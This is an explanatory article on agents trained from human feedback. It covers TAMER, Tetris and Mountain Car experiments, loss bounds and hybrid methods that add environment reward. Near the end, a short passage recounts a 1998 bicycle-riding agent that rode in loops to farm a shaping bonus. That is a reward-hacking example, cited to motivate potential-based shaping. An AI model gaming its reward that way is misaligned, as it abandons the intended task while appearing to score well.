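# Performance limits of agents trained only on human feedback

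## Trainer feedback, environment reward and what counts as a ceiling

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or robot that acts) learns which actions to take from a numerical reward. This reward usually comes from the task, such as lines cleared in Tetris or pins knocked down in bowling, and is called the environment reward. An environment-only agent learns from nothing else. Since the 2000s, some researchers have replaced the environment reward with feedback from a person. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad, and the agent learns from these signals, called the human reward. A human-only agent learns only from human reward, while a hybrid agent learns from both. Human-only agents are appealing because nobody has to write a scoring function and the trainer need not know how to program. It is less clear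 how good they can become and whether the trainer limits their performance.

### States, actions and return

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state *s* and picks an action *a*. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with transition probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. In the version of Tetris that researchers use, the state is the board and the falling piece, and an action is a final resting place for that piece. A policy assigns an action to every state. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as a single game.

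The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the agent is myopic and only the next reward counts, while at 1 a reward a thousand steps away counts as much as one now. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s* and following some policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the expected return from following the policy starting in state *s*. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in any state, and its values are written Q* and V*. An agent that knew Q* would not need to plan, since it could follow a greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest value in each state.

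An environment-only agent has to learn these values from experience, which is hard because the consequences of a move can be delayed. A badly placed Tetris piece may leave a hole that ends the game forty pieces later, but its immediate reward looks the same as that of any other move that clears no line. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt, 2023) describes the difficulty as learning an action's influence over an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The agent must play many games before it can distinguish the bad placement from the harmless moves around it.

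A person who knows the game can see a bad move, such as one that leaves a hole, as soon as it is made. Knox and Stone (2008) used this idea in *TAMER*, which introduced Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement (TAMER). Their agent maximises only the immediate human reward and ignores all later reward, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken each action's long-term consequences into account. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) went further and claimed that an attentive trainer removes the credit assignment problem of reinforcement learning. Strictly speaking, the problem moves to the trainer, who still has to connect each action with its distant result, so the agent's apparent foresight is as good as the trainer's.

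### The TAMER loop

The agent learns a reward model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the human reward an action would receive in a given state. In its simplest form, the method repeats four steps.

1. The agent reads *h*, the human reward that the trainer has given since the previous time step.
2. If *h* is not zero, the agent subtracts the model's prediction for its last action from *h* and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. If *h* is zero it changes nothing, because the trainer may have looked away, or may be content with the behaviour.
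3. The agent observes the new state and computes Ĥ(s, a) for every available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction, waits for the next time step and starts again.

The Tetris agent's model was a weighted sum of about twenty features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes, and the agent learned by changing the weights. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the trainer's key presses as labels, and it doesn't use the game score at any step.

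When actions come too fast for a person to label one by one, the agent spreads each signal over several recent actions. Knox and Stone did this for Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks between two hills to gain momentum and the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds. They assumed that a trainer's signal arrives between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the behaviour it refers to, with every delay in that range equally likely. So if the trainer presses a key exactly at the end of a time step, the latest action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

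How good a TAMER agent can become depends partly on how it ranks actions and how it explores. If Ĥ ranks the actions in each state as the trainer would, the agent behaves exactly as it would with a perfect model of the trainer's feedback, however wrong the predicted values are. The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, so it tries a different one only when repeated punishment lowers that prediction below another action's. Knox and Stone found this sufficient for their tasks, but added that the agent needs another way of choosing if the trainer is unaware of some actions or does not know their value. Otherwise, the agent may never try a good action that the trainer has not thought of.

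Because the agent pursues only human reward, the trainer alone defines what is optimal for it. Their general expectation is therefore that its performance on an objective score should be "limited by the information provided by the teacher". The paper words this as an expectation ("we expect"), and their experiments did not set out to test it. *Interactive Shaping of a Tetris Agent Using the TAMER Framework* (Knox and Stone, 2009), a shorter demonstration paper from the same year, gives the same argument but uses the firmer "will be limited". How restrictive this limit is depends largely on what "information" means.

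### A choice between two actions

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards. Action B gives nothing now and a reward of 10 after three steps, provided the agent makes the right moves in between. With a discount factor of 0.9, B is the better choice because it is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, while A is worth 1.

In the first case, the trainer can see two steps ahead. Within that horizon A yields 1 and B yields nothing, so the trainer rewards A and punishes B. The model learns to rank A above B, and the agent takes A. Further training cannot help, because each new key press reinforces that ranking. The agent ends up 6.29 short of what was available, even though it has learned the trainer's preferences perfectly.

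A trainer may know that B leads to a score of 10 but be too slow to make the moves B requires. When this trainer plays, B always fails, so the best choice is A, which scores 1. When judging the agent's play, the same trainer rewards B and each correct move after it. The agent can make the moves, so it scores 10 and surpasses its trainer without having learned anything the trainer did not know.

The agent is myopic in both cases, with a discount factor of 0. If it applied this discount factor to environment reward, it would choose A, since only the immediate 1 would count. Under the second trainer, it chooses B because the trainer's approval already reflects the later payoff.

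An agent trained only on environment reward can discover the value of B without help, but it must first reach the reward of 10 by chance. If each of the three follow-up moves offers four options, only one of them right, an agent that moves at random after B reaches the reward once in 64 attempts on average. Until then, B looks worthless to it. Given enough attempts, it will learn to prefer B, which the agent taught by the first trainer never will.

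### Four yardsticks

The example contains four standards against which one can hold a human-only agent, and they come apart even in so small a case.

| Yardstick | Trainer who sees two steps ahead | Trainer who sees B's value but is too slow to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer's own play | 1 | 1 |
| The trainer's judgement (the return of the behaviour that the trainer approves) | 1 | 7.29 |
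| An environment-only agent | 1 until it finds the payoff of B, then 7.29 | 1 until it finds the payoff of B, then 7.29 |
| The optimal policy | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Result: the human-only agent | 1 | 7.29 |

A trainer's own play is easy to measure by giving them the controls and recording their score. But it is a weak standard for whether an agent has gone beyond what its trainer knows, because people can often judge what they cannot do. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, who cannot match a professional athlete but can still give useful feedback. Knox and Stone's example was simulated helicopter piloting, where only an expert can control the helicopter but a non-expert can still tell good flying from bad. An agent that outscores its trainer may therefore still perform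 only as well as the trainer's judgment allows.

A trainer's judgement is harder to measure. A researcher would have to ask trainers which of two moves or stretches of play is better and check their answers against the outcome. The 2009 expectation properly applies to this judgement, because that is what a trainer conveys through key presses. To exceed it, an agent would have to draw conclusions from the feedback that the trainer did not, as an agent that plans several steps ahead over predicted human reward might. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, argued that a myopic agent's reward model can encode a policy but not the goal behind it, whereas an agent that values later reward could learn the goal and find better behaviour than its trainer knows.

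The environment-only agent shows how much a learner can gain from the task's own score, and sometimes that human knowledge holds a learner back. Zhang and colleagues cite Go, where an agent that learned from scratch through self-play outperformed one that began by imitating expert players. But the second agent learned from human moves and then from environment reward, so the comparison is little evidence about learning from feedback. Go also has an exact score that is easy to compute. Researchers can compute the optimal policy for a toy problem, but for a game with as many positions as Tetris they usually use the best score anyone has reached instead.

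### Speed, plateaus and ceilings

How fast an agent learns and how well it ends up performing are separate matters. Knox and Stone concluded from their 2009 experiments that TAMER agents reach a good policy after very few trials, while well-tuned agents trained only on environment reward reach a higher peak after many more. Which agent performs better therefore depends on the number of training trials.

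The comparison also depends on the unit, which may be games or episodes, frames (the single images of a video game), or minutes of human time. An environment-only agent that needs a thousand games may take a night of computing and no human attention, whereas a human-only agent that needs five games takes a person's full attention for all five. On a physical robot, where every failed attempt can break something, the agent that needs five games is the better choice. Counting games also makes human-only agents look better in one respect, because the count leaves out the trainer's years of experience with the world.

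A flat learning curve shows a plateau, but not necessarily a ceiling, which is a level that more training of the same kind would not pass. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, so the curve is flat after that point partly because they had stopped teaching. They stopped because they thought the agent could not get any better, and they may have been right about that agent. But after Knox and Stone gave the model a richer description of the board, a good trainer could get it to clear five to ten times as many lines per game as a similar trainer could before. They call this evidence anecdotal, and there was no controlled comparison. If it is even roughly right, the original plateau was due to what the model could represent, and the trainers' judgement could have supported better play. Locating a ceiling requires changing one thing at a time, such as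 the trainer, the amount of feedback or the model, and checking whether the curve moves.

### What errors in judgement can cost

There is a classical result on how much an agent loses by acting greedily on values that are slightly wrong. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if an estimate Q̂(s, a) lies within ε of the optimal value Q*(s, a) for every state and every action, then the greedy policy loses, from any starting state, at most

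2ε / (1 − γ)

compared with the optimal policy. The reason is simple enough. The agent picks a wrong action only if its estimate is at least as high as that of the right one. Each of the two estimates is off by at most ε, so the wrong action is worse by at most 2ε. The same mistake can recur at every later step, and the discounted total is 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is the formula above. With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 the loss is at most 10.

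Singh and Yee's main theorem covers state values, where the agent knows the payoffs and transition probabilities and errs only in estimating the values of the next states. The limit is then 2γε/(1 − γ), or 9 with the same numbers. At γ = 0.99 the factor in front of ε is 198, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as "pessimistic but finite". The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) also describe this limit as quite likely loose.

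The choice between A and B shows how loose such a limit can be. The true gap is 6.29, so a trainer who misjudges each action by as much as 3 still ranks B first. At worst, A looks like 4 and B like 4.29. The agent loses nothing in that choice, though the bound with ε = 3 would allow a loss of 60. The result limits how badly the agent can do, so it sets a floor under performance but not a ceiling.

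Singh and Yee's result was not about human trainers, but it applies to them because, as Knox and Stone observed, a reward model for an agent with discount factor 0 is also an action-value function. With γ = 0 the bound shrinks to 2ε, but it limits only the loss of *human* reward, so the agent will nearly satisfy the trainer without any guarantee about its score. A guarantee about the score requires Ĥ to approximate the task's own Q* at the task's own discount factor. The error ε then has two parts, the distance between the trainer's feedback and the true values and the distance between the model and the feedback. More key presses can reduce only the second part.

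This requires a lot of the trainer. The feedback would have to estimate long-run value on the scale of the score. Presses worth +1 or −1 do not, although rescaling might sometimes fix that. The estimate would have to hold in every state, including states the agent has never visited in front of the trainer and states that look deceptively good. It would also have to stay consistent over time, but Knox and Stone suspected, without having studied it, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. The two-step trainer fails on the first comparison because, with an error of 7.29 about B, the guarantee only limits the loss to 145.8, which is too loose to be useful.

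It is also not possible to check whether a given trainer is good enough. Singh and Yee note that ε is unknown if the optimal values are unknown. They propose measuring instead how much the estimates change when the agent updates them once with the payoffs it receives. An agent trained only on human feedback cannot do this, because those payoffs are environment reward, which it does not receive.

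## Tetris: a fast start and an early plateau

Knox and Stone first tested TAMER in 2008, when nine people each taught an agent to play Tetris. They compared the agents' scores with those of agents from earlier research that had learned only from the environment.

### Nine trainers

The board was ten columns wide and twenty rows high, the seven shapes were equally likely, and the agent could not see which piece came next. For each piece, the agent chose from a list of legal placements. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019) reports a median of 17 placements per piece. Pieces came at less than one per second, so the trainer could judge where one piece had landed while the next fell. The trainer could strengthen the feedback signal by pressing the key repeatedly.

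Five of the trainers knew artificial intelligence well and four had no background in computer science. Knox and Stone asked them to train for the highest score but told them nothing about how the agent learned. Each trainer practised for two runs, and the published data come from the third. In their instructions, Knox and Stone told trainers to expect the real session to last about fifteen minutes and ten games, and gave teaching advice, such as punishing more often until the desired move appears and then rewarding it heavily. The prize for the best total was a bottle of vodka or a dinner.

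The agent described the board with 21 numbers: the ten column heights, the nine height differences between neighbouring columns, the height of the tallest column, and the number of holes (empty cells with a filled cell somewhere above them). For each legal placement, it calculated the resulting board and the change in each number. The reward model was a weighted sum of these changes.

By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned from the game score.

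| Agent | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| RRL-KBR | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

RRL-KBR, a form of relational reinforcement learning, estimates the value of a move from its similarity to moves the agent has already tried. Policy iteration plays a batch of games, fits the weights to predict future score, and uses the new predictions to choose moves in the next batch. Cross-entropy search plays games with many random sets of weights, then draws new sets at random from near the best scorers. The genetic algorithm breeds new sets of weights from the most successful ones.

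TAMER did lead at game 3, but the table exaggerates its lead in places. Ramon and Driessens, who built RRL-KBR, had another version that reached about 42 lines by the third game, but they rejected it because it had lost that skill by the fifth. The policy iteration row lists 1,500 games to reach several thousand lines, while Knox and Stone's text gives about 50. They also write that this agent started with hand-coded weights that already cleared about 30 lines, which doesn't fit its listed score of zero at game 3.

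The genetic algorithm may have had a different kind of advantage. In their review, *Building Controllers for Tetris*, Thiery and Scherrer (2009) point out that the same research group's 2005 agents could see the next piece as well as the current one. If the 2004 agent in the table could too, its 586,103 lines are not comparable with the other scores.

### Why policy search starts slowly and ends high

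Cross-entropy search and the genetic algorithm are both forms of policy search, which evaluates a set of weights only by the games played with it. Nearly every random set plays badly at the start, and the agent must try many before it can tell which to keep. Knox and Stone note that the best-performing methods run a policy for as many as 500 games before each update. A trainer's feedback, by contrast, can change the weights after a single piece.

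Random variation in scores slows policy search further. Thiery and Scherrer report evidence that a fixed Tetris player's scores roughly follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Under that distribution, a player whose mean score is twice another's still loses one in three single-game comparisons between them. An algorithm that picks winners from one game each will therefore often pick the wrong ones, and averaging over more games takes time.

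Using only the score also helps policy search later. Its weights don't have to predict anything, so they only need to rank placements well. Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer (2013), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris*, conjecture that good Tetris policies are easier to represent, and so to learn, than the values of the positions they lead to. This would explain why policy iteration, which has to estimate those values, stalled at a few thousand lines.

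Policy search also learns from far more play than any trainer could watch. Clearing 348,895 lines takes about 870,000 pieces, because each line uses ten cells and each piece supplies four. Thiery and Scherrer's programs place tens of thousands of pieces per second, so they finish such a game in about a minute. At one piece per second, a trainer would need ten days to watch it. The difference between a very good player and an excellent one may appear only after hundreds of thousands of moves, and no trainer in this experiment saw more than a tiny fraction of that many.

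### Why the curve went flat

Feedback increased until the third game and then fell steeply, although later games lasted about as long. Most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game, so most agents then played with frozen weights, and the later ups and downs of the curve came from chance. The highest score of the experiment, 809 lines, came in the ninth game. With nine trainers, that score alone added about 90 lines to the game's average, more than the whole average at the supposed peak.

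However, chance alone is unlikely to explain the 809 lines. If that agent's true average had been 66 and its scores had followed the exponential distribution, it would have reached 809 about five times in a million games, and the experiment had only ninety. That agent was probably much better than the average one, so the group curve doesn't show large differences between trainers. The curve is also imprecise, because even if all nine agents had been equally good, the average of nine games would have a standard error of 22 lines.

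Knox and Stone reported in 2008 that trainers stopped because they did not think they could make the agent play any better. In a footnote the following year, they wrote that trainers usually stopped once the agent had "reached satisfactory performance". If trainers stopped after trying and failing to improve the agent, that is some evidence of a limit in the agent, but if they stopped because they were satisfied, we learn little about what further teaching would have done.

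The instructions may have encouraged people to stop training. The emailed version told trainers who got bored because their agent was "too good and never loses" that they could speed up the game and stop giving feedback, but the Mountain Car instructions warned that trainers might settle for an agent that "could be much better". In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) suspected from their own observation that trainers accept a range of policies as good enough, and that boredom may widen this range. Li, Hung and colleagues later studied how to keep trainers giving feedback, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*.

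Nobody tested what would have happened if the nine trainers had continued. Knox and Stone claimed that their agent, unlike other Tetris agents that model a value or reward function, does not lose its skill with further training, but their evidence came from training done by one of them.

### The same features, very different scores

The description of the board probably doesn't explain why TAMER ended so far below cross-entropy search, because both agents probably used the feature set that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis introduced in 1996. Thiery and Scherrer say that the cross-entropy agent used this set, while Algorta and Şimşek say that it used six features designed by Pierre Dellacherie. Thiery and Scherrer's account is more credible because they later rebuilt and improved the cross-entropy method themselves, and Knox and Stone agree with them. The table gives the scores from Thiery and Scherrer's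 review for environment-only agents with the 1996 feature set, and adds TAMER.

| Method | What it learns from | Lines per game |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Trainer's key presses | 66 |
| Policy iteration | Game score | 3,200 |
| Linear programming | Game score | 4,700 |
| Policy gradient | Game score | 6,800 |
| Cross-entropy search | Game score | 350,000 |

The one visible difference is that TAMER uses the change in each feature, while the cross-entropy agent evaluates the resulting board. For a weighted sum this makes no difference to which placement wins. Write f(now) for the features of the current board, f(next) for those of the board after a placement, and *w* for the weights. Then

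w · (f(next) − f(now)) = w · f(next) − w · f(now)

The last term is the same for every placement of the current piece, so subtracting it leaves the ranking unchanged. If a TAMER agent had the weights that cross-entropy search found, it would choose the same moves and, under the same rules, clear about 350,000 lines. The model could therefore represent excellent play, so its form did not cause the plateau at 66 lines.

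Knox and Stone suspected that the learning rule caused the plateau. TAMER adjusts its weights a little after each signal, always with the same step size, and other agents that learn this way also do badly at Tetris. When they tried Sarsa(λ), a standard method that makes similar small updates from the game score, the agent cleared only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. TAMER did about twice as well with human feedback, so the trainers may not have been the main limit.

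They also suggested that a weighted sum of these features might be good enough to play well but not to predict human reward. This could matter when the agent updates its weights. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 3 for a good placement, and the trainer presses the approval key once, for a reward of 1. The error is −2, so the update makes the agent value that placement less, although the trainer approved of it. A policy search would not change the weights, since the agent had already picked the right move.

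Knox and Stone reported, from anecdotal evidence, a five- to tenfold improvement after they gave the model a richer description of the board. They added the depth of the deepest well (a column of empty space between filled cells), the total depth of all wells, and the squares of all 23 resulting features, for a total of 46. Since the old features were already enough to clear 350,000 lines, the new ones probably helped by making the trainer's feedback easier to fit.

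With the original features, raising a column by one row changes the model's prediction by the same amount whether the column is low or nearly at the top. With squared heights, going from 2 rows to 3 increases the feature by 5, while going from 15 to 16 increases it by 31. If a trainer tolerates a small risk on an empty board but punishes it on a full one, the model with squared heights can match that feedback, while the simpler model has to average the two responses.

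The gain would bring the agent to about 330 to 660 lines, still less than 1/500 of the total for cross-entropy search.

### Did the agents outplay their trainers?

Knox and Stone reported no scores for their trainers' own play in 2008 or 2009, so the published experiment does not show how well the trainers could play Tetris. The instructions for the Tetris trainers do not include a session of playing the game, whereas the Mountain Car trainers first drove the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest route. In the abstract of his 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, Knox writes that people can train agents without detailed knowledge of how to perform the task, but he mentions no measurement of how well the trainers performed it.

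The experiment therefore is not evidence that a Tetris agent surpassed its trainer or that its trainer held it back. A fair comparison would also need to let each trainer choose placements from a list with no time limit, as the agent does, because Thiery and Scherrer point out that speed is the main difficulty for a human player. If nine trainers played ten games each, their average would be uncertain by roughly 10%, or somewhat more if they differed greatly in skill.

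Such a test would still leave open how good the trainers' judgement was, but the history of Tetris programs offers a hint. Dellacherie, who described himself as an average player, wrote the following rule for evaluating a placement:

−4 × holes − cumulative wells − row transitions − column transitions − landing height + eroded cells

The cumulative wells penalty grows faster than the depth of the well. Transitions are changes between filled and empty cells along a row or column. The last term multiplies the number of lines cleared by the number of the piece's cells that disappear with them. Dellacherie's rule cleared about 660,000 lines per game on average and was the best one-piece player on record until 2008. An average player therefore knew enough about good boards to support play ten thousand times better than the TAMER agents'. But Dellacherie set the weights by trial and error, so he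 could use the results of many games to correct his judgement, which an agent trained only on human feedback cannot do.

### Tetris scores since then

Environment-only agents soon passed Dellacherie. Thiery and Scherrer, in *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross-Entropy*, combined his features with new ones and reached about 910,000 lines on the original game. Most researchers use a simplified version, where a piece always has room to enter the board. On that version, Algorta and Şimşek give a score of 35 million lines for the same research. They credit Gabillon and colleagues with 51 million lines in 2013, the highest score they list for an agent that does not see the next piece. That agent learned partly from positions that Thiery and Scherrer's program had reached.

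Algorta and Şimşek nevertheless claim that expert players without time pressure play far better than any of these programs. They give no human score to support this, and a direct test is hardly practical, because an expert who placed one piece per second without a break would need about four years to clear 51 million lines.

Long games are also a problem for researchers, so some use smaller boards or harder versions of the game. In SZ-Tetris, only the two zigzag shapes appear, and scores drop to the hundreds. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) compares controllers written by AI coding agents with earlier results on this version. The controllers cleared an average of 180 to 223 lines, depending on which set of values the experimenters gave the coding agents. The best published network trained on the game score averaged 294.8, but it didn't have the limit on computing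 time that applied to the controllers.

Scores on standard Tetris rose, but learning the game quickly remained difficult. In 2019 Algorta and Şimşek still considered it an open challenge to find an algorithm that reliably learns Tetris from little experience, since the best methods needed hundreds of thousands of samples. The nine trainers of 2008 had brought their agents to 66 lines in three games, and a typical game had at most a few hundred pieces.

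## Mountain Car and Cart Pole: adding environment reward to trainer feedback

In Tetris, the best agents trained only on environment reward cleared several thousand times as many lines as the agents trained by people. The gap was much smaller in Mountain Car, the other task in the 2009 experiments. The car starts at a random point near the bottom of a valley between two hills and has to reach the top of one of them. At each step, the agent receives the car's position and velocity, then accelerates one way, accelerates the other way or does nothing. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the score for an episode is the negative of the number of steps the car took.

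### Nineteen trainers against two Sarsa agents

Knox and Stone had nineteen people each train three agents for twenty episodes per agent. They treated the first agent as practice and reported results for the other two. They compared these agents with Sarsa(λ), the environment-only method that had done poorly at Tetris. Sarsa keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, it adds the reward received to the discounted estimate for its next action, then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. The parameter λ controls how much of this correction also goes to earlier steps. The Sarsa agents used the same kind of model and features as the TAMER agents.

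Knox and Stone tuned one Sarsa agent to maximize reward over its first 3 episodes and another over its first 20. They varied one setting at a time, kept the best value, and repeated this fifty times or more. The learning curves leave out the episodes used in this search, which makes Sarsa look slightly better.

On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode Sarsa agent throughout. They beat the 20-episode Sarsa agent for the first five episodes and then roughly matched it. Agents taught by the five best trainers stayed ahead of both Sarsa agents, while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode agent. Knox and Stone ranked trainers by their agents' scores, so some of this spread would appear even if all nineteen trainers were equally good. Four of the trainers had no background in computer science, and their agents did as well as the others or marginally better.

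Knox and Stone conclude that well-tuned environment-only agents reach a higher final peak than agents trained only on human feedback. This conclusion rests mainly on Tetris. Their Mountain Car data don't show it, since the two kinds of agent performed equally well when the experiment ended at twenty episodes. Mountain Car is probably also easier than Tetris for a trainer to judge. A good agent reaches the top in about 100 steps, or fifteen seconds, so the trainer still remembers how an attempt began when it ends.

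### Four ways to use both signals

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) described human reward and environment reward as complementary. Human reward is rich in information but flawed, because people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. Environment reward is flawless because it defines the task, but it carries little information at each step. Knox and Stone therefore froze a reward model Ĥ that a person had already trained and used it to guide a Sarsa(λ) agent that learned from environment reward.

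Knox and Stone tried eight ways of adding environment reward to trainer feedback. Four worked well enough to include in a follow-up study, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012), which also named them. In each, a weight β sets the strength of the trainer's influence.

- **Reward shaping** adds the predicted human reward to the environment reward, R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a), and the agent learns from the sum.
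- **Q augmentation** adds it to the value estimate instead, Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a). The agent uses Q′ both when it chooses an action and when it updates its estimates.
- **Action biasing** uses the same sum only for choosing, so the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a). It updates Q from environment reward alone.
- **Control sharing** takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a) with probability min(β, 1). Otherwise the Sarsa agent chooses as it normally would.

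Reward shaping is the oldest of these ideas. Thomaz and Breazeal had earlier added a trainer's signals directly to the environment reward in a virtual kitchen, without learning a reward model. GUIDE, a hybrid from 2024, also adds the two kinds of reward together.

Except in Q augmentation, β shrinks after every episode. In the 2010 study, each new β was 0.98 times the previous one. Under control sharing with β starting at 1, the agent uses the trainer's model for every choice in the first episode, about half of the choices after 34 episodes, and 13% after 100.

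### How fading removes a trainer's mistake

The earlier choice between two actions shows the effect of the shrinking weight. The trainer who sees only two steps ahead approves of action A, worth 1, and disapproves of action B, worth 7.29. Suppose the model therefore predicts +1 for A and −1 for B.

Now let an action-biasing agent start with β = 10, and assume that it already knows the true value of both actions. It scores A at 1 + 10 = 11 and B at 7.29 − 10 = −2.71, so it still takes A. If β never changed, no amount of environment reward would alter this choice. B comes out ahead only when

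7.29 − β > 1 + β

which means that β must be below about 3.15. With β shrinking by 2% per episode, the agent switches to B after 58 episodes, and the trainer's mistake no longer limits it.

The agent must still discover what B is worth, and the trainer can slow this down. While β is large, the agent rarely tries B, and when it does, it still has to find the payoff by chance. Fading the trainer's signal therefore removes the ceiling but leaves the agent with the same search problem as an agent that learns only from environment reward. If the trainer knows that B is good and approves each correct move after it, the agent can collect the reward of 10 on its first attempt. Its own estimates then start to rise from real payoffs, and by the time β is small they can lead it to choose B without the trainer's help.

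### The 2010 results

Knox and Stone used the models of two trainers from the 2009 experiment, one whose agent scored near the middle of the nineteen and one whose agent scored best. They ran each hybrid at least thirty times, for 500 episodes per run. They measured the total reward over each run, which favours fast learners, and the average reward over the last 100 episodes, which reflects final performance.

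Action biasing collected the most total reward with both models, followed by control sharing, and essentially tied for the best final performance. Several hybrids finished above both Sarsa alone and the frozen TAMER agents, so they had surpassed what the trainers had taught the models. Knox and Stone reported no scores for the trainers, so it is unknown whether the hybrids also drove the car better than the trainers could.

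Sarsa might have needed more time, so Knox and Stone ran it for 1,000 episodes. It averaged −98.8 per episode over the last 100. Nearly all the hybrids that had finished above Sarsa after 500 episodes still outperformed this. Knox and Stone suggest that Sarsa might never catch up, but their evidence is weak. They made only ten of these longer runs, and they had tuned Sarsa for total reward over 500 episodes rather than final performance. They also reported only the best of the four to six strengths they tested for each hybrid. They acknowledge that more effective algorithms for Mountain Car exist.

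With the best trainer's model, only action biasing and control sharing collected more total reward than the frozen TAMER agent, which had stopped learning. Reward shaping and Q augmentation did not, although both had beaten Sarsa. The frozen agent therefore collected more reward over 500 episodes than Sarsa, which learned throughout. This comparison leaves out the trainer's teaching episodes, but these were few compared with 500.

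The starting values of Q mattered a great deal. Sarsa alone did best when every estimate started at 0, which is optimistic because every real return in Mountain Car is negative. Any action the agent tries soon looks worse than the ones it has not tried, so it explores widely. But when the trainer's model steers the agent towards good actions, the estimates for those actions fall. The agent then prefers the actions the trainer would have avoided, and it can correct their inflated values only by trying them. Knox and Stone fixed this by starting the estimates at about −120, roughly the score of a decent policy. A good action then gains value when the agent takes it, and almost every hybrid did better.

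Most of the methods that failed changed the Sarsa agent's model at the start. One added Ĥ as an input feature, and another added an action that did what the trainer's model would do. Training Q to imitate Ĥ before learning began helped only a little. These methods may have done poorly because Knox and Stone tuned Sarsa's settings for the original model and kept them for all the variants.

### A second task and learning at the same time

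The 2012 study repeated the Mountain Car experiment with the four named techniques and added Cart Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced upright and earns +1 for every step the pole stays up. One of the two researchers trained the model for Cart Pole. A technique counted as fully successful if it beat both Sarsa alone and the frozen TAMER agent, on total reward and on reward at the end of the run.

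| Technique | Mountain Car | Cart Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Beat Sarsa on both measures, and TAMER at the end of the run | No significant change from Sarsa |
| Q augmentation | Beat Sarsa on both measures, and TAMER at the end of the run | Full success, but well behind the two below |
| Action biasing | Full success | Full success |
| Control sharing | Full success | Full success |

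The 2010 study had reported each method only at its best strength, so Knox and Stone now varied β widely. Action biasing and control sharing again performed best, with no clear winner between them. Techniques did better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they interfered with the update of Q. Reward shaping, the method researchers most often propose for human feedback, influences the agent's actions only indirectly, by changing the rewards it learns from. Action biasing changes the choice of action directly, and the agent still learns its value estimates from the environment's reward alone.

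In these experiments, the trainer had finished before the Sarsa agent began. Knox and Stone also built a version in which a trainer can step in at any time, which rules out a weight that simply shrinks on a schedule. Their agent instead keeps a trace, between 0 and 1, for each feature of the state and action. The trace rises when the trainer is teaching and that feature is active, and decays otherwise. With e as the list of traces and f as the list of current feature values, the weight is

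β = c × (e · f) / (sum of the values in f)

where c is a constant. If two features have the values 1 and 0.5 and their traces are 0.8 and 0.2, the fraction is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. With c = 100, which they used for action biasing in Mountain Car, β is 60. In a part of the task where no one has taught recently, the traces and β are close to zero, and the agent relies on its own estimates.

One of the researchers trained these agents, starting either in the first episode or after Sarsa had learned alone for 20 episodes in Mountain Car and 25 in Cart Pole. Every hybrid did better than Sarsa. The closest result was control sharing in Cart Pole with the later start, which earned almost twice Sarsa's reward. Teaching from the start gave the highest reward over the whole run. Knox and Stone also compared periods of equal length starting when the teaching began. The agents that had already learned from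 environment reward did better in three of four comparisons and equally well in the other. Knox and Stone call the benefit of late training conclusive, but that is too strong a claim for three runs per condition by a single trainer who had designed the method.

### Which added rewards are safe

Adding a bonus to the environment reward can change the task, and the new task may have a different best policy. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent extra reward while it learned to ride a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus again and again. The following year, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which bonuses cannot have this effect. They attached a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. The bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is then

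F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

These bonuses cancel along any path. From a start state s₀, the discounted total is

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

provided that the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. The total depends only on where the agent started, so it is the same for every policy and cannot change which one is best.

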